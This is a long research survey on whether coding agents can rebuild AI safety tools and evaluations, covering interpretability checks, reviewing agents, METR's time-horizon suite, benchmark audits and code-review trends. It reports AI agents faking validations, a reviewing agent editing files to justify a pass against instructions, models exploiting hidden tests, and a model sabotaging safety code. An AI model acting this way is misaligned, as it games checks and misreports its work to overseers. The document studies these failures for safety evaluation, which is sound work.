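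The tool can also have blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on activations from models with a secret word became bad at reading that concept. So a failed reading may mean the concept is absent from the model or the oracle has learned to ignore it, and an agent has to test for both.

### Agents that review the work

People can at least check the work behind a tool whose output nobody can check. Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago argued in a talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. In one of his examples, an agent's "validation" only checked whether a component was on a list that it had received as input. Other agents claimed to have removed parts of a model and measured the effect, but their code didn't do this.

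His group built a reviewing agent, MechEvalAgent, which Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Story is Not the Science*. It runs on Claude Code and reads a project's plan and code as well as its report. It checks whether the three are consistent, reruns the experiments, and tests whether the findings hold in a new setting. The group tried it on 30 interpretability projects: ten replications and ten open-ended studies by agents, and ten repositories written by people. Three of the researchers completed the agent's checklists by hand. Its answers matched theirs more than 80% of the time, compared with about 45% on average for versions that could only read the report or couldn't run the code.

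The people found 87 failures. The agent caught 67 of those and reported another 51. If all 51 were real, the people missed 37% of the known failures and the agent missed 14%. The agent usually took under half an hour on the agents' projects, while people averaged 2.2 hours per project.

Many of these are errors a safety team would want caught. One report gave a correlation of 0.66, but a rerun gave 0.72, because the research agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. Another report attributed a behaviour to certain components, but removing them had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random ones. People were better at some other things, such as noticing that an apparent average of +0.13 came from a single task.

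Bai and colleagues judged the projects themselves, with one person judging each project. In early runs, the reviewing agent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. The team then restricted its file access and tracked every change, but it still sometimes altered code that it was supposed to copy and rerun exactly.

Tan ended his talk by admitting that his group didn't know how to evaluate the evaluator. Comparing it with human reviewers only partly solves the problem because the humans can be wrong too, as Haklay and colleagues found in their own comparison. The comparison is most convincing when the question is whether the code did what the report claims. It is much weaker evidence that the agent would object to a faithfully reported experiment that measured the wrong quantity inside an unfamiliar model.

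### What made success measurable elsewhere

Agents have done much better on a related problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a small model with a known fault and asked them to remove the fault through further training. The ten faults included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and received a score.

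For each safety benchmark $b$, the score measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

$$\operatorname{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b-\text{baseline}_b}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this number over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't score well without making progress on every benchmark.

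For every fault, the best method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced nearly all the faults when tested with Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was unfair. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which presumably scored well by chance.

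People supplied most of what made this possible. They decided what counts as deception when they built the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues included a benchmark only after extensive validation. A separate evaluator did the scoring, the operating system blocked the agents from the hidden data, and a monitor read each method's code before it ran. Agents still cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. When the agents had only one benchmark to work on, the gains didn't generalise. The feature-labelling agent had a similar problem because it worked towards a narrow set of scores.

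Chen and colleagues chose these faults because success was measurable, and they contrast them with problems where it is harder to measure, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't say. Checking a new interpretability tool is mostly the harder kind of problem. A model that has stopped deceiving people will usually behave differently on a good test, but a feature can have the wrong label without any change in the model's behaviour. Researchers could still build benchmarks for these tools, and the prompt edits from Karvonen and colleagues are a start because their answers come from measured behaviour.

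Agents did worse without such a scoreboard. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave unpublished research questions to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they fit the pattern of agents handling the engineering while people who know the question raise the objections.

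### A worked example

Suppose a company releases an open model that carries information in a running state, and a team asks an agent to rebuild its feature-finding tool. The agent writes code to record the state after each token, trains a sparse autoencoder on the recordings, and labels the features. It confirms that recording the state leaves the model's output unchanged and that the training loss falls. It can then run several checks without help:

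- *Planted features.* Make artificial activations from known directions and see whether the tool recovers them.
- *A random-model control.* Run the same tool on a copy of the model with random weights.
- *Interventions.* Turn a feature up or down and see whether the output changes as the label predicts.

For the planted features, the agent picks $m$ directions $d_1,\dots,d_m$, adds them together in random sparse combinations with some noise, and trains the autoencoder on the result. It compares each planted direction with the closest direction $w_j$ that the autoencoder has learned:

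$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j\,\cos(d_i,w_j).$$

An $R$ near 1 means that the tool found the directions the agent used to build the data. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because in a space of 1,000 dimensions even the closest of 16,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of little more than 0.1. This is a good test of the training code, but the agent built the data by adding directions together, and nobody yet knows whether the new model stores concepts that way. The agent could get closer to the real case by training copies of the model to keep secret words. Someone would then have to judge whether success on planted secrets carries over to natural behaviour, which it didn't for three tools that read activations.

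In the random-model control, the agent runs the whole procedure, including the labelling, on a model that has learned nothing. If labels average 84% on detection for the trained model and 80% for the random one, the 84% is weak evidence that the tool has found learned concepts. A person has to decide how large the gap should be, which is hard because a random network still receives real text and may have a real feature for a single common word. The control also depends on what the agent randomises. If it keeps the trained word representations and scrambles everything else, more features will remain than if it scrambles the whole model.

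Interventions come closest to showing that a feature does something. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had their agent look for a feature connected with explosives and then push the model's activations in the opposite direction. This weakened the model's refusal of a matching dangerous request, but the model still refused an unrelated one and answered harmless questions normally. The agent in the example could do the same and compare the result with an equally strong push in a random direction. But it would have to choose how hard to push, and Parkhamchuk and Payne found that pushing too hard produces gibberish. In a model with a running state, it would also have to choose when to push and for how long, because a change at one token can persist into later ones. An agent that tries enough settings will probably find one where the label looks right. Even a success that didn't come from such a search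 wouldn't confirm the label, because refusals might depend on something other than explosives that the direction also represents.

The team can make all of these checks harder to game by borrowing from Chen and colleagues. The agent should write down what counts as a pass before it sees any results. A person should plant some of the features and keep them where the agent can't read them, so that the agent doesn't design the whole test itself.

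After that, people have to read some labels. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample, for instance 5%, without knowing which labels the automatic checks have flagged. For an autoencoder with 16,000 features that would be 800 labels, or about 133 hours of work at ten minutes each. A smaller sample is enough to estimate the overall error rate. If 38% of the labels are faulty, a sample of 100 gives that figure with a standard error of

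$$\sqrt{\frac{0.38\times 0.62}{100}}\approx 0.05,$$

or five percentage points, for about 17 hours of work. But the estimate doesn't tell anyone which of the other 15,900 labels are wrong. If a safety monitor is going to rely on one feature labelled "deception", somebody has to investigate that feature.

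## What it takes to rebuild an evaluation

A wrong feature label mostly misleads researchers, but companies and governments also act on evaluation scores when they judge how dangerous a model is. An evaluation has five parts that a team may have to rebuild:

- the harness
- the tasks, with whatever files and tools they need
- the scoring
- human baselines, which show how well or how fast skilled people do the same tasks
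- comparability, meaning that people can set a new score beside the old ones

Coding agents have made the harness easy to build. They can also write tasks and scoring code quickly and have become useful for finding faults in them, but people still decide which tasks and scores are sound. Agents can't supply human baselines, and they can make new results comparable with old ones only while the old models and tasks are still available.

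METR dealt with all five parts in January 2026, when it rebuilt its time-horizon suite. It introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and it gives priority to evaluations that bear on the risks of models acting on their own. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR models the chance $p$ that an AI agent completes a task as

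$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}},$$

where $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, and a model with a horizon of five hours usually works much faster than that.

### Moving to a new harness

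METR had run the suite on Vivaria, a harness that it built in 2023. For the new version, Time Horizon 1.1, it switched to Inspect. To test the switch, METR (2026) ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses and estimated their horizons in minutes:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
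| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

The differences between the two harnesses go in both directions and are small compared with the uncertainty. On Vivaria, the confidence interval for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 104 to 1,285 minutes. When METR compared scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts suited them. METR also ran three models on the new tasks in both harnesses, and each model's horizon differed by at most three minutes between them.

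Agents can easily run this kind of check, but a team can't skip it. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* cites an Epoch AI analysis in which changing only the scaffold moved scores on a coding benchmark by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. So an agent could write a harness that passes all its software tests and still shifts every score.

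METR also avoided writing most of a new harness by adopting Inspect, which was already widely used. A team with a broken harness can often switch to an existing one too, which would probably save more work than having an agent write a replacement.

### Writing sound tasks

METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks from an existing collection called HCAST after they passed METR's quality checks. It also removed 15 of the original tasks and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, a model could easily game the task, or the scoring had errors. For 13 of the updated tasks, only the estimate of human time changed. An author of METR's 2025 paper, commenting under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said the team had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, citing the resources needed to create good ones.

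Developers of other well-known benchmarks also found many faults when they looked. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real problems in open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check whether the fixes work. To build it in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500.

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company then audited 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, had serious faults in the tests or the description. The most common fault was tests that required details the description never mentioned. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never names, so a model that fixed the problem with a differently named function failed.

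Models had also seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on the project's release notes. A public evaluation can therefore become unreliable even without a paradigm shift, because developers train models on public code. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task were impossible, no model could pass more than about 70%, so the best models must have passed some of the broken ones. That can happen when a test is too lenient to catch an incomplete fix,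 or when a model guesses or remembers an unstated requirement.

Mistakes evidently occur in handwritten benchmarks as well as in ones like SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks were collected automatically from the history of software projects. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of them. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12. Rebuilders can therefore fairly say that agents don't have to be perfect to match what people produced.

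### Who found the errors

AI did a growing share of the auditing, which also supports the case for rebuilding. In the SWE-bench Verified audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The audit used AI mainly to check whether models had memorized the answers, by having GPT-5 question three other models.

For SWE-Bench Pro, an automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and past attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, Codex agents ran the tests, read the surrounding code and examined how models had failed, and a researcher made the final judgement from the agents' summaries. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, and the engineers judged 249 to be broken.

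The agent review found about 80% as many broken tasks as the engineers did, presumably with much less human time. It did worst on tests that were too lenient, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. That would be a serious gap in a safety test, because a lenient test can pass a safeguard that doesn't work. The engineers saw only the flagged tasks, so the audit can't show how many broken ones the filter missed among the other 445.

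AI also found faults that FrontierMath's vetting had missed. According to a May 2026 note on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI believed most of the flags were correct. It planned a thorough human review and published the corrected set a month later.

Models are worse at noticing faults in a problem while they are solving it. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* describes SOOHAK, a benchmark whose 64 authors had to write their problems without AI. It includes 99 flawed problems, for which a model gets credit only if it points out the flaw. No model tested got credit on even half of these, though newer models may do better. A team that has agents write tasks should therefore check for faults in a separate review, since an agent that solves its own task may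 not notice that the task makes no sense.

### Deciding what counts as success

Comparing outputs character by character, as MirrorCode does, leaves little to argue about. METR had much more to decide when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's horizon in three ways:

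| How METR treated cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure gives credit only for honest solutions, but it may understate what the model can do, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding exploits, which is a real and worrying skill but not the one the task was meant to measure. Excluding the cheating runs avoids that choice, but it left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been particularly informative.

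Writing code can't settle which of these rules is right, because that depends on what people want to use the score for. For example, one company may want to know whether a model could do a week of useful research, while another wants to know whether its test environment can contain the model.

Once people have chosen a rule, agents can help apply it. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and then several people review the flagged runs and decide the scores. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the roughly 1,000 runs in an evaluation could in theory finish in a day, but the process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Some of that time goes to checking, and some to restarting runs when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing.

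Many useful tasks have no automatic score. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. Using a model as the judge would be cheaper, but models can't yet do every kind of judging reliably. In a test METR published in November 2026, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

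### Timing people

To measure how long a task takes people, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that should take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. The old suite had measured times for 6 of its 14 long tasks, so the measured share fell from 43% to 16% as the suite grew harder.

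In a post from March 2026, METR (2026) worked out how rough these numbers are. About 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. A task that somebody estimates at eight hours could easily take two hours or thirty-two. Timing more people helps. METR put the standard deviation of the logarithm of a single timing at 0.78, so the mean of $n$ timings is, four times in five, within a factor of

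$$e^{1.28 \times 0.78/\sqrt{n}}$$

of the true length. That factor is 2.7 for one person and 1.8 for three.

Errors in the estimated task lengths inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks that look longest are disproportionately ones that somebody overestimated. A rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

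Better baselines take many hours of skilled work. Timing three people on each of the 31 long tasks would take at least 744 hours, even if everyone succeeded. At the $75 to $150 an hour that Epoch AI and METR assumed for MirrorCode, this would cost roughly $56,000 to $112,000. Timing three people on a task that takes a working week requires 120 hours. Agents can't reduce these hours, because METR wants to measure how long people take. If models' time horizons double every four months, the hours needed to time people on a task at the limit of the models' ability will double at the same rate.

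An agent could instead estimate how long the tasks take humans, and METR could compare the estimates with measured times on the shorter tasks. For tasks longer than anyone has timed, METR would have to trust that the estimates stay accurate.

Critics doubt even the measured times. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls METR's human sample small and biased. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses a variant of the measure that compares models directly with the human testers, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with them. If better-motivated people would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the model's horizon falls to 36 minutes. In the same analysis, the expected date of human-level performance moves only from early to late 2026, so the trend seems less sensitive to the human baselines than any single model's score is.

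### Linking new scores to old ones

METR re-ran only 14 of the 33 models that had scores on the old suite. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed big changes to the software that lets them call tools, and some were too far from the frontier to affect the trend. METR had run two models, a version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks in the old harness before OpenAI retired those models. Old models serve as the reference for a rebuilt evaluation, as the old program does for a software rewrite, and an agent can't recreate a model once a company withdraws it.

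The re-runs let METR separate the effect of the harness from that of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was originally 289 minutes, then 270 with the old tasks on the new harness, and 320 with the new tasks on the new harness. The harness therefore lowered the estimate by 19 minutes and the new tasks raised it by 50, although both changes are well within the noise. The added long tasks also made the estimate less uncertain, lowering the upper end of the confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

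Other models' horizons moved further, with GPT-5's rising by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 falling by 57%. Because older models mostly went down and newer ones up, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Someone comparing the old chart with the new one could mistake the change of tasks for faster progress in AI.

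METR revised its figures again on 3 March. Its fitting code had included a penalty on large values of $\beta$, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. An agent could make that correction in minutes, but not if its only check were whether its results matched the old output.

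The corrected figures still depend on choices that reasonable people could make differently. A model that occasionally fails very easy tasks gets a flatter curve and so, oddly, a longer horizon. METR calculated that if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimate would have dropped from 12 hours to 9. Leaving out the public tasks lowers the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than anything in the analysis.

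### Evaluations that agents build

Models almost immediately became too capable for the rebuilt suite. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated and in need of longer tasks. The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November and included results on much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace METR will keep needing harder tasks, so it has good reason to want agents that can make them.

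METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers didn't find a single one useful, Newsroom America reports. This is the most direct evidence on whether agents can rebuild an evaluation, and it comes from models that can do a week's work when a program can check the answer. It also weakens the case for having agents draft hundreds of evaluations and keeping the best ones. Drafts may cost almost nothing, but somebody has to read them, and that time is wasted if none are good.

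Still, this was one test with one group of judges. METR's staff know the existing evaluations well and presumably want new ones to add something, so they might reject a competent design that a less specialised team could use. METR also asked for designs, but an agent given a good human design may be able to write fifty more tasks of the same kind, which is closer to what Hobbhahn had in mind.

The founder of a project on Manifund, an early member of the UK AI Safety Institute, had led an evaluation programme that took about 200 researchers and 12,000 hours of work. He worried that people might not be able to build harder tests fast enough as models improve. With a 2025 grant, he planned to map how people build evaluations and then try to automate the steps with agents, but the plan included no results.

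Agents have succeeded at a smaller job. Epoch AI needed the 68 mathematical problems in a newer benchmark written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Another project had already translated 50 of them, and Epoch AI directed AI to translate the other 18. All 18 passed an initial review, but they were fairly simple, and Epoch AI cautions that errors may remain because its staff aren't Lean experts. Lean can check that a proof establishes a given statement, but a person still has to check that the statement matches the problem the mathematicians meant.

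## Who can vouch for a tool that agents wrote

Epoch AI's 18 Lean translations may all be correct, but a mathematician who wants to use them has little evidence of that, because their reviewers aren't Lean experts. Even when a tool is correct, other people need to know enough about it to have good reason to rely on it.

### Where trust in research software comes from

Trust in research software can come from a named person or group responsible for it, from years of user reports, and sometimes from a second version that another group wrote independently and that gives the same results. Rewriting the software from scratch weakens some of these sources of trust more than others.

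A project can keep its maintainer's name and most of its users after a rewrite, but the maintainer may no longer understand the code, and the users' experience was with the old version.

The biggest loss is probably the record of bugs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language write the same program, the decision logic for an imaginary missile-defence system. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed a screen of 200 random tests. On a million further inputs, 21 of those 48 made mistakes, and the commonest mistake affected about 420 inputs. The chance that 200 random tests catch an error of that size is

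$$1-(1-0.00042)^{200}\approx 8\%.$$

A team would need more than 7,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of hitting the bug. A library with hundreds of users processes that many in ordinary use, although this helps only if somebody notices the wrong answers. If developers added a test for each old bug, the rewrite can reuse those tests and so keep that part of the library's track record.

If the old tool still runs, and the agents worked from its documentation instead of translating its code, then the two versions are independent and agreement between them is evidence that both are correct. MirrorCode's agents worked this way. Agents that port code line by line are more likely to copy its mistakes.

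A thorough public test suite can also give people reason to trust a tool. The web developer Nolan Lawson, in *You can just choose how many bugs you want now*, describes having an agent write an implementation of IndexedDB, a standard way for browsers to store data. He thought that if it scored close to 100% on the public tests, he could be reasonably certain it had no bugs, because independent browser makers had spent years adding odd cases to those tests. He adds that most companies have no comparable suite for their own code. Most safety tools are too new to have one.

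A stable interface matters for a related reason. Some researchers who study how people can steer groups of research agents object to letting an agent generate a new display whenever somebody wants one, because learning a new layout each time leaves less attention for the results, and because the agent may hide something important, deliberately or not. One reader of their proposal replied that special frameworks would be unnecessary if agents were faithful and had good judgement. That may be right for ordinary research, but a safety team often can't assume that an agent is faithful, because that is what the team is testing.

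### More code, less human review

Users who can't check a tool themselves might hope that somebody at the organisation that publishes it has read the code, but that is becoming less likely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many *pull requests* (proposed changes that colleagues can review before they join the main code) as in early 2025. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same months gives a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times.

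The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Review did slow work down, since AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from a person's first review to merging, but the company kept up mainly by letting more pull requests skip human review.

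The company merged roughly the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that the code was as good as before. A merge rate means less once reviewers have become more lenient, and developers only undo a change when they notice a problem. He et al. say their measures miss defects, incidents and how hard the code is to maintain. An interpretability library that reads the wrong activations without raising an error would probably look fine on all of these measures.

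*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a similar pattern in 224 organisations with public AI code. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. The figure for changes with no detectable AI use was 46%, which suggests that reviewers are stretched generally or that a lot of AI use goes undetected.

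In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers to study how AI coding tools affect both coding activity and software releases. Developers who used every kind of AI coding tool saved 180% more bundles of changes to their projects, but worked on only 50% more projects and released 30% more software. The gap is slightly exaggerated because the 30% leaves out any effect of autonomous agents. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't estimate that effect because these agents can't release software themselves. Without autonomous agents, coding activity rose 140%, which is a fairer comparison with the 30%.

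They explain the gap by human work that AI hasn't sped up, such as reviewing changes and launching products, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. Suppose that $A$ is the amount of AI-written work, $H$ is the human effort at the next stage, both start at 1, and both carry equal weight. Output is then

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 A^{-3}+\tfrac12 H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

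If $A$ grows without limit and $H$ stays at 1, $Y$ stays below $2^{1/3}$, about 1.26. The equal weights are only for illustration. People who no longer write code could also spend that time on review, which would raise $H$.

Demirer and colleagues had only indirect evidence of quality, from ratings and downloads. People published more new apps, but total use of new apps didn't rise. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data can't show which. Neither study measured whether the software was correct.

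### When the builder is the kind of model under test

The model that writes a safety monitor or test may be the model that the tool will examine, an earlier version of it, or a competing model trained in much the same way. The scientists who had agents rewrite STAR didn't face this problem, because the agents had no such connection to the RNA.

A safety tool that an agent writes can be flawed by accident. If a model tends to treat flattery as helpfulness, a sycophancy detector that it writes may miss flattery for the same reason. Some flaws may not be accidental. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat during training also weakened safety code that researchers asked it to write.

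Suppose an agent rewrites the scorer for a simulated bank, and the new scorer treats any tool call it can't read as harmless. It passes all the ordinary tests, but a model that sends malformed transfers gets a clean record. A user might not be able to tell whether this was an oversight or sabotage, because the code would look the same either way.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the general problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler could add a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see the trick, so Thompson added a second one that would insert both tricks whenever the compiler compiled its own source. After compiling that version once, a programmer could delete both tricks from the source. The source would then look clean, but the compiler would keep putting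 the password into login and both tricks into every new version of itself. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Coding agents are easier to check than Thompson's compiler in one respect, because their mistakes are in the source code or the test data, where a person could find them by looking. But if one model writes the tool and its tests, reviews both, and then summarises the review for a busy maintainer, the maintainer has no check that is independent of the model.

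In the 2000s, the computer scientist David A. Wheeler worked out a partial solution to Thompson's problem. To test a suspect compiler, you compile its source code with an unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the same source again, and compare that final program bit by bit with the suspect one. If they match, the suspect compiler does nothing that its source code doesn't show, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same trick. You therefore don't have to trust the unrelated compiler completely, as long as you believe it doesn't share the fault.

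### Cheap bug-finding

The simplest reply to all this is that agents are also good at finding faults. Lawson says that finding bugs now takes almost no effort, and that in a complex system you can get as many as you ask for, including subtle ones that people would have missed for years. His impression has some outside support, since AI also found faults in FrontierMath that expert vetting had missed. In principle, agents could find as many bugs in a rewritten tool in a week as its users would report in years.

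Fixing bugs still takes effort. Lawson finds it exhausting to think through AI-generated bug reports one after another and decide which ones matter. Agents left to fix everything in a loop tend to add a separate patch for each bug, which leaves the code messy and harder for the next person to understand.

The endless supply of reported faults is also a problem for anyone who wants to vouch for a tool, because users need a verdict and the agents never return an empty list. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked coding agents to accept or reject finished implementations, and the agents were right 53% of the time. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject correct code. Lawson's experience is consistent with both results. An agent that reports faults in everything will find most of the real ones, but you can learn little from its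 reports about whether a particular tool is sound.

Outside information helps a lot more. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the last, and the agents finished 51% of the chains correctly. When the agents learned from hidden tests that a request had failed, and had one chance to repair it, they finished 59%. People had written those tests for the original software, so here too somebody had already built the reference.

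### A different model as reviewer

A team could have one company's model write the tool and another's review it. *The End of Code Review*, a 2026 paper arguing that agents can replace human reviewers, relies partly on this approach. It proposes requiring several agents, possibly running on different models, to agree before anyone accepts a change. It also acknowledges that a model may miss the flaws it tends to write.

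*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the arrangement on 116 programming problems. The reviewer could read and rewrite the draft but couldn't run it.

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude fixed 26 of Codex's drafts and broke 5, while Codex fixed 3 of Claude's and broke 13. Review by a different model evidently isn't enough. Most of the pattern fits a simpler explanation, that the better programmer was also the better reviewer. Even Claude reviewing Codex's drafts did slightly worse than Claude on its own.

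*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found more support for mixing models. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by a different model together caught 56.7% of planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so again the gain may come from the outside reviewer's ability. Song had to discard a baseline run whose records might not have been genuine model output, so I'd treat the exact figures with caution.

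Safety teams might prefer to have an older, better-understood model check the work of a newer one that they don't yet trust, but the older model would be a weaker reviewer, the kind that did damage here. A team can limit the damage by letting the reviewer raise objections but not edit the code, so that a bad review wastes time without breaking the tool.

Different models also make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 comparison of several hundred models, found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more often. So as models improve, a second model may catch a smaller share of the first one's remaining errors. Much of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which have only a few wrong answers, so it probably overstates the problem for code.

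### Several rewrites of the same tool

If code costs almost nothing to produce, a team could have agents write the tool three times and compare the results. Engineers have tried this with human programmers since the 1970s, calling it *N-version programming*. It works best if the versions fail independently. But in a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers worked separately, and their programs still failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance.

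Ron and colleagues repeated that experiment with agents, using a missile-defence program, and got a similar result. At least two versions failed together on 429 of the million inputs, when independent failures would have produced about 115. Most of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. The program needs the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which is much too big when the points form a long, thin triangle. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three programming languages.

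Comparing versions still helped. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible set of three versions, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The vote removed unusual errors, including those of one version that had failed more than 10,000 times, but it couldn't remove errors that two of the three versions shared.

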